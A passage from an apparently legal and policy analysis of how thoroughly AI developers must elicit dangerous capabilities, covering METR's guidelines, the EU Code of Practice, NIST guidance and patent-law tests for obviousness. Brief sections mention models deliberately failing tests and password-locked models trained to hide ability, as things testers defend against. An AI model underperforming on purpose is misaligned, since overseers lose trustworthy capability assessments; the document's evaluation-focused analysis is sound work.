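Insurers would also have to judge the quality of a developer's tests to set a price. An insurer of Massachusetts doctors did something similar in July 1987, when it began offering anaesthetists a discount for using capnographs and oxygen monitors. Cass reports that 97% of the insurer's anaesthetists had installed both within six months. An insurer that offered AI developers a discount for testing with tools and large token budgets might change common practice faster than a series of lawsuits would, but it would first have to decide which techniques to require.

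## What evaluation guidance asks of developers

Several organisations have published guidance on elicitation, which an insurer or a court can consult to learn how a careful tester works. None of it binds a court in a negligence case. Most of it leaves the choice of techniques to the tester and focuses on how to look for weaknesses in a test and what records to keep.

### METR's procedure

In 2024, METR published example guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities. The guidelines are meant to help a tester measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without doing all of that work. The tester uses two sets of tasks, a practice set for trying things out and a test set for the final score.

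The procedure starts with basic elicitation, in which the developer trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, then gives it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and manage tasks too long for its working memory. METR expects large developers to have much better agents than this. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the tester should use the strongest. The hypothetical hacking test of 1 March would fail this step because it had no command line.

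The tester then reads the failed attempts and sorts them by how easily someone could fix them.

| Type of failure | Example | On the practice tasks | On the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix every one | Fix it and run the task again, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Make a good-faith effort to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
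| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Make a reasonable attempt to fix it | Leave it, or treat it as spurious |

A trade-off is easy to fix for one task, but the same fix might cause trouble on others. For example, telling the model to check its work less would save tokens on one task but let mistakes through on another.

The tester keeps working on the practice tasks until it has fixed every spurious failure and dealt with the other major causes of failure. If new causes keep appearing, it may stop after dealing with the five most important.

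Sorting the failures can change a release decision. Suppose the developer in the hacking case adds a command line, and the model solves 47 of the 100 exercises. Of the 53 failures, 9 are refusals, 3 are crashes of the practice server, 8 are due to excessive checking, and in 33 the model never found the flaw. Counting the refusals and crashes as successes raises the score to 59, and also counting the cases of excessive checking raises it to 67. If the danger threshold is 50, the developer would need more safeguards at 59 or 67, but not at the raw 47.

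Counting a refusal as a success may overstate the model's ability, since the model might have failed the exercise anyway. A developer that finds this unfair can stop the model from refusing and run those exercises again.

Each failed run should come with a note of what went wrong, so outsiders can check the sorting from the transcripts. METR also lists warning signs. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test suggests the tester has fitted the agent to them. If the score falls significantly after the tester excludes or repeats some runs, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

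A tester can also try the whole procedure on a password-locked model, one trained to act less capable unless the prompt contains a password. Good elicitation should bring out the model's full ability without the password. METR suggests this test but doesn't require it.

### Checking the declaration later

When they finish, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that another team would be unlikely to do much better. They also declare that any safety margin they used is large enough.

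In a footnote, METR narrows the declaration about easy improvements, so testers only have to warrant that no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week, and testers don't have to rule this out.

This is close to the idea of a reasonably available technique, because it depends on what people knew and had reason to expect. Leaving out ReAct probably wouldn't have made the declaration false in early 2024, since its results on other tasks were so mixed, but leaving out a command line almost certainly would have.

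The guidelines leave some doubt about whose knowledge counts. The declaration concerns what the testers themselves know, so a team that never reads the literature could make it honestly. The footnote refers to known approaches without specifying who has to know them. Including approaches known to others in the field is better for safety, because the declaration provides little assurance if testers can sign it more easily by knowing less.

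METR recommends two checks afterwards. Another team can try to raise the score significantly, and evaluators can compare the abilities they projected with what agents using the model later achieve.

If a second team raises the score from 47 to 80 with the first well-established method it tries, the declaration was probably wrong, but it may have been reasonable if the team had to try ninety different methods. The team should therefore record everything it tries, including what fails. A method invented after the declaration doesn't make the declaration false, but it may show that the safety margin was too small. Finding no improvement is reassuring only if the team was skilled and made a serious effort.

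When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are distinct. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", which a developer that used another procedure could quote in its defence. The warning matters most for METR's own inventions, such as the sorting rules and the limit of five causes, whereas other people's experiments support giving a model tools and room to reason.

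### How large a safety margin should be

To choose a safety margin, a developer needs some idea of how much a model might still improve. In a companion experiment, METR measured how much GPT-4 improved through work done after its initial training. The 195 test tasks included simple programming, server repair, hard exam questions and two very easy hacking challenges.

| Version of GPT-4 | Agent | Success rate |
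|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | Simple | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Simple | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | METR's best | 38% ± 6 |

The best agent had extra tools for browsing and editing files. At each step it also produced eight possible actions, and a second version of the model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose one.

METR estimates that OpenAI's training added 26 percentage points, about as much as METR's best agent gained from using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own improvements, which represent roughly a year of work on scaffolds, added 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple agent with the same model.

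A margin of 8 points would be too small. If the errors on the 30% and the 38% are independent, the true gain could be as much as 16 points. A cautious developer would use 16 points as the margin, and so would call a model that scored 38% safe only if the danger threshold were above 54%.

Even 16 points may be too little, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left out some obvious techniques. METR also thinks dangerous abilities may have more room for easy improvement than ordinary ones, because OpenAI had probably done less to develop them. But METR chose tasks that agents of this strength could partly do, which may have exaggerated the gains.

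A margin measured on one set of tasks is also hard to apply to another. Ten attempts instead of one raised GPT-4's score on the InterCode hacking challenges by 15 points, while METR's 8-point gain came on top of an agent that could already run commands. The remaining gain can be far larger after a test with a bare prompt, as it was when Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's buffer overflow score from 0.05 to 1.00, an increase that no ordinary margin would have covered.

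### Best practice and the state of the art in the EU Code

The most demanding guidance is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The chapter is for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

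Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Models released before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

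The Code's glossary distinguishes best practice from the state of the art. Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as best at a given time. The state of the art is the forefront of research, governance and technology, and it "goes beyond best practice". A developer held only to best practice could defend a weak test by showing that its competitors tested the same way, but that defence fails if the standard is the state of the art. The Code is therefore closer to Judge Hand's view of tugboat radios than to the English rule on professional opinion.

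Taken literally, the definition has the odd result that a technique stops being the state of the art and becomes best practice once every developer accepts it, even if nobody knows of a better one. The intended meaning is presumably that developers should use the best methods known, whether or not their competitors do.

German law has a similar set of three standards, which the Federal Constitutional Court described in its 1978 decision on the Kalkar nuclear reactor. The lowest, the generally recognised rules of technology, is what most practitioners accept. The middle standard, the state of technology, doesn't depend on general acceptance. Under the highest, the state of science and technology, an operator must take whatever precautions the latest science shows to be necessary, and can't get a licence if those precautions are not yet technically possible. The Code's "best practice" roughly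 matches the lowest standard, and its "state of the art" roughly matches the middle one. Its elicitation rules don't go as far as the highest, which might require a developer to hold back a model because nobody yet knew how to test it properly.

The Code leaves open who decides what the state of the art is. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of a memo written with an Oxford research group, proposes three criteria for a state-of-the-art method: developers must be able to adopt it, its benefits must justify its burden, and outsiders must be able to check the claims made for it. Because cost would count under these criteria, the state of the art would be very close to what is reasonably available. That standard is more lenient than the European development-risk defence, under which cost probably doesn't matter.

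The Future Society also wants the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to keep a register of state-of-the-art methods. If the entries were dated, they could settle many disputes about when a technique became known.

### What the Code requires of a test

Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as failing a test on purpose. Its examples include more test-time compute, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

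The test must match how people are likely to use the model. The model has to get scaffolds and tools equivalent to those in the products the developer is planning or considering. The developer must also take account of systems that already use similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A company that sells its model as a coding agent with a command line would break the Code if it tested the model's hacking ability without giving it a command line.

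Signatories must also match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, but the Code doesn't specify how capable those people are. It defines one type of attacker in detail, roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but uses that definition for protecting the model from theft, not for testing it. Developers write their own misuse scenarios, so a company could make the requirement much easier to meet by leaving out government hackers. The AI Office would then have to argue that the scenarios were inadequate.

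Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need technical expertise and knowledge of the risk, which members can show with a relevant doctorate or three years' experience. They must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. They also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find bugs that lower the score.

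The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. A company that spent only one afternoon on its hacking test would struggle to justify that, but spending 20 days does not guarantee good elicitation. The period has to cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the test, and a team could use all of it and still test the model with only a bare prompt.

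The Code also gives developers little excuse for not knowing about published techniques. Measure 3.1 requires them to gather information about each risk and use it in designing their tests. Literature reviews and web searches are among the suggested methods. Small companies can submit less detailed reports, but the Code doesn't lower the elicitation standard for them.

The Code lets a developer skip outside testing of a model that is no riskier than an older, safe one. The comparison relies partly on simple benchmarks, so a poor scaffold could make a more dangerous model look equally safe. To prevent this, the Code applies its general evaluation standard to those benchmarks too.

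### Margins, updates and written reasons

Measure 4.1 requires developers to apply a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, though the Code doesn't set a number for it. The margin must allow for possible under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and improvements in the model's abilities after the test.

A developer with good records could estimate a safety margin from how much later work raised its earlier models' scores. If the scores of its last four models rose by 5, 9, 12 and 20 points, a margin of 10 points would have been too small for two of them. The follow-up checks that METR recommends would provide these figures. The estimate should also include gains from newly invented methods, because attackers can use those methods.

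Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision to release the model and explains how it elicited the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. One such condition could be the publication of a much better hacking agent.

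Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the report's justification. Examples include new tools, more computing power during use, and major advances in evaluation methods. If a newly published scaffold doubled the scores of similar models, the developer would probably have to update its report. As with the product liability directive's moving date, a test can become inadequate after release, but the Code gives the developer a reasonable time to respond.

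Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, including when the model's abilities haven't changed. A developer might try to rely on this exception when a new elicitation method appears, since the method doesn't alter the model, but the duty to respond to better evaluation methods would still apply.

Outside teams can help find such problems. Measure 3.5 requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay publication of the results by more than 30 business days. This would give a second team much of what it needs to check a METR-style declaration, although the Code doesn't require developers to make such a declaration.

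Measure 10.1 is the most useful provision for later disputes. Developers must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of their key decisions and, when they rely on a particular method to comply, their reasons for choosing it. These requirements make it harder for a developer to avoid damaging evidence by writing nothing down.

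The duty to give reasons clearly covers the methods a developer chose, but less clearly those the developer rejected. Leaving out an expensive agent might count as a key decision, whereas dropping one of fifty prompts probably wouldn't.

### Government guidance outside the Code

AISI uses its elicitation protocol in its own work, so it is evidence of what an expert government tester does rather than a set of duties for developers. The protocol calls for a baseline, a pilot study and precautions against leaking test answers. It also calls for researchers to fix glaring failures, exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, and report what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so they are a weak basis for calling someone else's test careless.

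*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more general advice for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the United States. It advises evaluators to record the settings they tried, those they discarded and why, and to score every model by the same rules but adapt the prompts when they want to know what a particular model can do.

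The network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: a few for exploring, typically 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It describes tuning a test on the tasks that produce the final score as one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

However, splitting the tasks makes the final score less precise. If the developer in the hacking case kept 25 of its 100 exercises for the final test, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points, compared with 10 points if it used all 100. The network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks usually matters more. The developer might do better to write new exercises for the final test.

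This advice doesn't fully cover tests of agents, which include most of the hacking evaluations discussed so far. For agent tests, the network refers readers to other work, including an example protocol by METR. More than two years after METR described its elicitation guidelines as educated guesses, there is still no detailed international standard to replace them.

American guidance is also provisional. In a January 2025 draft on managing misuse, NIST, the US government's standards agency, said best practices for evaluating models were still changing. The draft's suggestions are not meant to suit every situation, and a developer that prefers another method can document it and explain why it works at least as well.

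A newer draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft from 30 January to 31 March 2026 and asked which practices were established and which were only emerging. A claimant therefore can't assume that everything in the draft was common practice. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published a final version. In August, NIST (2026) asked organisations experienced in AI evaluations to comment on another draft, AI 200-2.

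### How developers' published tests compare

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight developers had reported about elicitation. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, found large differences.

| Developer and model | Some of the elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits and automatic summaries in hacking tests; five attempts on long virology questions; prompts revised after studying failures |
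| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at hacking challenges; tools in hacking tests; versions trained not to refuse |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests; tools; agents that reason and reflect on their work |
| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok-4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

The table shows only what companies reported in 2025, and a developer could have tested its model thoroughly without publishing anything about it. The last row also does not show that five companies broke the Code. Llama 4 and R1 came out before the Code existed, and xAI is the only one of the five companies on the Commission's list of signatories.

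The fuller reports also leave gaps. OpenAI mentioned special training, scaffolds and prompting but didn't specify which tests used each of them, so a reader can't tell whether a low score on a particular test followed thorough elicitation. Knowing the number of attempts isn't enough either, since 50 attempts with a poor prompt may reveal less than five with a good agent.

The reports are more useful as evidence of what was practical. By November 2025, three leading developers had reported using tools and repeated attempts in hacking tests. A company of similar size that left out these techniques in 2026 could hardly claim that they were obscure or too difficult.

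Outsiders may never see enough to judge whether most companies comply. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries.

### What guidance proves in a negligence case

Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act, but the Code's objectives state that this isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Following the Code proves even less about negligence, which is a separate question for national courts, and breaking the Code doesn't automatically make a company negligent.

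The Code is most persuasive as evidence of what developers knew. It names scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and test-time compute as ways to avoid under-elicitation. After July 2025, a leading developer could not easily claim not to know about these techniques. The published advice on breathing monitors served a similar purpose in the Washington hospital case.

The Code is weaker evidence of how much effort a developer owed. Its standard is deliberately higher than best practice, so a developer can fall short of it and still have taken reasonable care. In the hypothetical case where 20,000 attempts cost $6 million, the developer could argue that its early results justified stopping, even if someone else considered it state of the art to make more attempts.

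A claimant has a stronger argument against a signatory, because it has publicly committed to these methods and should have the reasons for its choices in writing. But if courts treated every broken commitment as negligence, they would discourage companies from signing and hold those that never signed to a lower standard for equally dangerous models. It would be fairer to judge both kinds of company by whether the technique was worth its cost, and to use the signature only as evidence that the signatory knew about the technique and thought it practical.

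Guidance can also help the developer, as the official noise limit helped average employers in *Baker*. The Code offers less protection because it rarely gives such a definite limit. A factory can measure its noise, but a developer has to work out what the state of the art is and keep up as it changes. Guidance also protects a developer less if the developer knows more than the guidance reflects, as two of the companies in *Baker* did. A developer that knows its own coding agent is much stronger than METR's minimum scaffold shouldn't test with the minimum.

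The network's July 2026 advice can't show what a developer should have known in March 2026, although the practices it describes may be older. A draft that NIST later changes or drops is still evidence of what experts were discussing at the time.

European guidance may influence courts elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code might show which norms will shape expectations of leading developers worldwide. An American judge could accept the Code as evidence that a technique was feasible. But the developer could reply that NIST still considered good practice unsettled, and that a voluntary European code shouldn't determine American companies' legal duties.

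A company's public claims about the Code may create a separate risk. If it advertised state-of-the-art testing but tested with only a bare prompt, the FTC could ask whether it had misled customers, even if nobody was harmed.

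## Telling an omission from an advance in method

Guidance can tell a developer to use tools and scaffolds, but it can't settle whether one particular improvement, found months later, was something the developer should have tried. METR sorts a model's failures by how easily a tester could fix them. Investigators can sort later improvements in a similar way, by where the extra points came from:

1. a repair to a fault in the test
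2. more of a resource already in use
3. a published method carried over from another field
4. a new combination of published methods
5. a new method
6. a method that needs a product released later

One improvement often combines several kinds of change, and each has to be judged separately. For example, Palisade's InterCode agent combined old prompting methods, extra attempts, and OpenAI products that came out after Google's test.

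### Repairs to the test

HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, includes a test in which an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. The grader checks the booking database only when the conversation formally ends, and HAL's general-purpose agent often stopped after its last message without formally ending the conversation. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found that the grader had scored only 51% of this agent's conversations and that HAL had stored the rest as failures. Grading every conversation by the same rule raised the agent's score from 0.30 to 0.43 without rerunning the agent.

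Question 1 decides a case like this. The agent did nothing differently, so the rise isn't evidence of under-elicitation. Nor does all of the rise reflect ability, because most of it came from tasks that only require looking something up, which an agent passes as long as it doesn't change the database. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33.

The developer may still have been careless in relying on a broken test. Liu thinks carelessness is the wrong explanation for HAL's errors, because its builders are known for rigorous work, each component was sensible by itself, and a review of any single component would probably have found nothing wrong. That is a good defence for a leaderboard, but a weaker one for a developer that uses the score to decide whether to release a model, since counting how many runs the grader scored takes very little time.

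Testers who see a score of zero across many trials should suspect the tasks or the grader before concluding that the model is incapable, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises. Software can now do some of this checking. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), scans of CORE-Bench, followed by human checks, found unclear answer formats and technical problems such as commands that timed out.

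### More of the same resource

When a rise comes from more tokens or more attempts, the tester plainly knew the method, and the dispute is about cost, which is question 4. Stopping early was probably an omission if the score was still climbing and the next step was affordable. McFadyen and colleagues measure the climb as

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2,

which gives percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call anything below 1 point weak. A model that solves 30% of tasks with 10 million tokens and 33% with 20 million is still gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so a developer that stopped there would need to show that going on cost too much.

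Developers can fairly object that somebody with a bigger budget can make any stopping point look careless. The growth figure answers much of this objection, because the developer could have calculated it at the time and an investigator can calculate it later from saved records. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends applying lower limits to a completed run, so that only the budget changes, not the model or the run.

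A flat curve is not always a good excuse, though. In the same paper, DeepSeek v4 Pro gained almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, but the testers had run it under a low limit, so they had little high-budget work to measure.

One resource can also help where another doesn't. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing, while letting the model submit revised answers raised its success rate by 14.2 points. That figure counts the best answer submitted, but models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who couldn't tell them apart would gain less.

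### Methods from another field

Robotics researchers had prompted a language model with the word "First," to make it list a robot's actions in order. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried the same word on school arithmetic, and one model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 77.3%.

The robotics method was public, so the argument would be about question 2, specifically whether a careful tester of arithmetic would have known of the method and seen that it applied. The tester probably wouldn't have, because few people who test arithmetic read robotics papers, and a prompt for planning a robot's movements doesn't obviously help with sums.

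Failing to borrow a technique from another field is more likely to be an omission when the two fields are close and the model fails in the same way in both. If a model loses track of its work during a long hacking exercise, for example, the tester has good reason to look at how coding agents keep notes. Testing the model without a similar way to keep notes would probably be an omission, particularly if the developer sells a coding agent.

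The developer's best defence is that methods often don't transfer from one kind of task to another. ReAct improved results on database queries but worsened them on command-line tasks. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, describes a method in which the model writes its reasoning as a program and a computer runs it. This works for mathematics and programming but less well for reasoning about meaning.

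### New methods and later products

A new method is the clearest case of an advance, because the answer to question 2 is no. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (May 2022) introduced a method in which a model splits a problem into smaller questions and answers them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. A tester who finished testing in March that year could not have read about it.

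A claimant would reply that few methods are entirely new. For example, people had been leading GPT-3 through mathematics problems one step at a time since 2020. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much research was still needed to turn those early examples into the finished method.

If the method needs a product that didn't exist yet, question 3 is decisive, and the developer is normally not at fault. It may be at fault if it already had its own equivalent. For instance, OpenAI could have forced GPT-4's output into a fixed format well before it sold that feature to customers.

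A newer version of a product can perform worse, so the exact version matters. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy on a revised CORE-Bench was about 40% higher with version 0.122 of OpenAI's Codex program than with version 0.130.0. If a developer tested with the newer version, someone using the older one could later get a higher score. It would be wrong to attribute that score to a later product, but few careful testers would think to try an earlier version unless their score had suddenly dropped.

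### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima and colleagues' main result is a harder case for the scheme. In May 2022 they reported that models reasoned much better when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". They used 12 sets of questions and 17 models, and ran most of the experiments on a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT.

After the model had reasoned, a second prompt made it state its final answer. This prompt was either worded to suit the type of question or was simply "The answer is". The table gives InstructGPT's accuracy in percent with each wording.

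| Questions | Suited wording, no sentence | Suited wording, with sentence | "The answer is", no sentence | "The answer is", with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 22.7 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 40.5 |
| Coin flips (is it still heads up?) | 12.8 | 91.4 | 53.8 | 87.8 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 12.7 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
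| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 64.0 |

The gains in arithmetic hold under either wording. On StrategyQA, the apparent gain of 42 points disappears when the second prompt is "The answer is", so it came from the answer wording and counts as a repair to the test. About half of the gain on coin flips disappears with the same change. The sentence also raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a large Google model, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but it did little for small models.

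Anyone could have typed the sentence years earlier with almost no effort, but that alone doesn't make omitting it careless, because the same is true of countless other sentences. Adding "Abrakadabra!" to the prompt gave a score of 15.5% on MultiArith, slightly worse than adding nothing. A tester needs some reason to pick one sentence over the others.

The exact wording mattered less than the idea of asking for reasoning. Kojima and colleagues tried nine phrases that invited the model to reason, and even the worst scored 45.7%. The relevant date is therefore when that idea became known, which was before May 2022. Reynolds and McDonell's *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* had proposed "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" in February 2021. It gave examples of what GPT-3 wrote in response, but didn't measure how much the phrase helped. The phrase scored 72.2% when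 Kojima and colleagues tested it. Reynolds and McDonell also credited blog and Twitter posts from 2020 by people who had guided GPT-3 through problems in conversation.

A mathematics test finished in early 2020 without such a prompt would not look careless. A test from late 2021 is a doubtful case. The idea was public and would have taken minutes to try, but it was one of several suggestions in an exploratory paper, which gave no figures to support it. If the test had concerned a serious danger, trying the prompt would have been well worth a few minutes. By late 2022, large gains had been measured on two companies' models, so leaving the prompt out of a reasoning test would have been an omission.

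By April 2022, researchers had already published chain-of-thought prompting, which gives the model worked examples with the reasoning written out. With eight of these, the same InstructGPT model scored 93.0% on MultiArith, compared with 78.7% using the new sentence. A tester who used a bare prompt that month therefore missed up to 75 points that a published method could have gained, regardless of the discovery in May. The tester might still have an excuse, because the method was only months old and badly chosen examples help much less. With examples borrowed from a commonsense test, the model scored only 27.0% on MultiArith.

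### Combinations of published methods

Most disputes will probably be about combinations, since most new agents are made of old parts. Patent law has long dealt with this problem. An inventor can't patent something obvious, and in *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966) the U.S. Supreme Court explained how to decide what is obvious. A court establishes what was already public, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary person in the field is. It then asks whether the difference would have been obvious to that person at the time.

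The U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007) concerned a patent claim on an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor at its pivot. Earlier patents had described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and others had described sensors and where to mount them. Carmakers were switching to computer-controlled engines, which needed the sensors. The Court held that the claim was invalid because a pedal designer of ordinary skill would have seen the benefit of combining the pedal with a sensor.

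The Court added that showing each part to be old is not enough, because nearly every invention uses old parts. There must also be a reason a skilled person would have combined them, even if nobody wrote it down. In later cases, the Federal Circuit also asks whether that person would have had a reasonable expectation of success.

Two combinations from Kojima and colleagues' experiments show how this could work for elicitation. One adds majority voting to the prompt "Let's think step by step". The model answers each question several times and its most common answer is used, as Google did with Gemini Ultra. Earlier work had shown that voting raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 56.9% to 74.4% when the prompt contained worked examples. There was every reason to expect voting to help with "Let's think step by step" too, and it raised the same model's score from 43.0% to 70.1%. A tester who knew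 both methods and had the compute for the extra answers would have had little excuse for using only one.

The other combination adds the sentence to eight worked examples. InstructGPT's accuracy went from 48.7% to 51.5% on GSM8K and from 93.0% to 92.8% on MultiArith. Both methods get the model to write out its reasoning, so a tester already using one could expect much less gain from adding the other. Voting helps in a different way, by removing occasional slips.

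A good test of whether failing to combine techniques was an omission is therefore whether each technique addresses a different failure that the tester could see. The combination of large token budgets and automatic summaries easily passes, because very long runs depend on the summaries. Much of Naptime passes too, since a model that writes a faulty input needs to see the error message, and one that commits to a wrong idea needs a fresh attempt. But a tester in April 2024 may not have expected the full agent to raise scores as much as it did.

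Developers will object that the claimant picked the winning combination with hindsight, since ten published techniques make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and nobody could test them all. Under *KSR*, a skilled person has good reason to try the solutions to a pressing need when they are finite in number, identified and predictable, which partly answers the objection. The number of combinations also matters less than it seems to, because many techniques can be used together. A tester can switch on tools, written reasoning and repeated attempts in the same run, and needs to test them separately only if the score falls.

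Published warnings against a technique favour a developer that left it out. The Court in *KSR* recalled an earlier case in which an inventor had built a battery with types of electrode that publications described as risky. The combination was not obvious because the battery worked unexpectedly well. ReAct's poor result on command-line tasks would similarly help a developer that left ReAct out of a hacking agent.

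### Where the patent comparison fails

Patents exist to bring out new knowledge. The Court in *Graham* described them as a reward and an inducement, which society should not give for small or obvious steps. Negligence law protects people from harm. An inventor cannot patent an obvious combination, but when a developer omits one, someone may suffer an injury that the developer could have prevented.

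This changes how likely success has to be. In August 2012, University of California researchers showed that CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, worked outside living cells. The Broad Institute described its use in human cells in February 2013. In *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc* (Federal Circuit, 2018), the university argued that the second step was obvious after the first, since six research groups had managed it within months.

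The court accepted that this was strong evidence of a reason to try. But it upheld the patent board's finding that skilled people would not have had a reasonable expectation of success, because similar systems had often failed in such cells. The university's own expert had written in September 2012 that only attempts would show whether the system would work in them. The judges acknowledged contrary evidence but said it was not their job to reweigh it.

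A safety tester doesn't need to expect a technique to work before trying it. In the example of an extra week of hacking tests, a 5% chance of revealing a missed ability justified spending $200,000. If six teams thought a combination was worth trying but doubted that it would work, that may be all a claimant needs for question 4. So a combination can deserve a patent even though a careful developer should have tried it.

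Conversely, an obvious combination may be reasonable to omit because it would cost millions of dollars to run or reveal something that hardly matters. Neither fact is an excuse in patent law, but either can decide a negligence case.

### When several teams find the same method

If several teams find a method independently within a few months, it was probably not far out of reach. In *Geo M. Martin Co. v. Alliance Machine Systems International LLC* (2010), the Federal Circuit treated this as persuasive evidence that an invention took only ordinary skill. The case was about machines that snap stacks of cardboard into bundles. The machines had to press evenly on stacks of different heights, and nearly everyone who faced the problem arrived at the same general design. The court also cited a warning from an older decision that two equally talented inventors may simply have had the same good idea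 at once.

The court's idea of a short time would not suit AI, where several generations of models can appear within a year. The court counted a machine that appeared about a year after the patented one, and relied on others that appeared three and five years before the patented one.

Several groups also reached the same prompting methods in 2022. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) cites three papers from that year, including *PAL* (November 2022), for solving mathematics problems by having a model write a program and then running it, and two for majority voting. This suggests that a well-staffed developer could have reached these methods too.

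But an investigator also has to establish when the developer could have found the method. *PAL* builds on the chain-of-thought prompts published earlier in 2022, just as the six CRISPR groups built on the August 2012 paper. A burst of discoveries after a publication shows that the publication brought the method within reach, but it is weak evidence about what a developer could have found if it finished testing before then. An investigator should list what each later team relied on and remove anything newer than the testing date.

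Later teams have some knowledge that never appears in their citations and that a developer testing a new model lacks. They may have heard that someone else got a high score, so they know that the model has the ability and that it is worth continuing to look for a way to elicit it. They may also know which tasks are broken.

Selective reporting is harder to correct for. Suppose five teams publish the same successful method. If six teams were looking for it, a competent developer would very likely have found it, but if 500 were looking, each had about a 1% chance, too low to justify the extra week of hacking tests. Failed attempts usually go unpublished, so a court would have to ask the successful teams how many other methods they tried, and look for teams that tried and gave up.

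One advantage of independent discovery over expert testimony is that hindsight can't have guided a team that found the method before anyone had announced it. Three such teams, working with ordinary budgets and only the literature of the time, would be better evidence that the method was obvious than three experts who say so years later.

### Deciding the doubtful cases

The table applies to each part of an improvement separately, once a re-run or saved records have shown how much that part contributed.

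| Later improvement | Deciding question | Probably an omission if | Probably not an omission if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair to the test | 1: cause | Never an elicitation omission, but careless testing if a quick check would have found the fault | The fault was hidden and the score looked plausible |
| More of a resource | 4: cost | The score was still rising and the next step was affordable | The score was flat over a wide range, or the cost outweighed the risk |
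| Method from another field | 2: known | The field was close and the model failed in the same way | Only specialists in a distant field knew of it |
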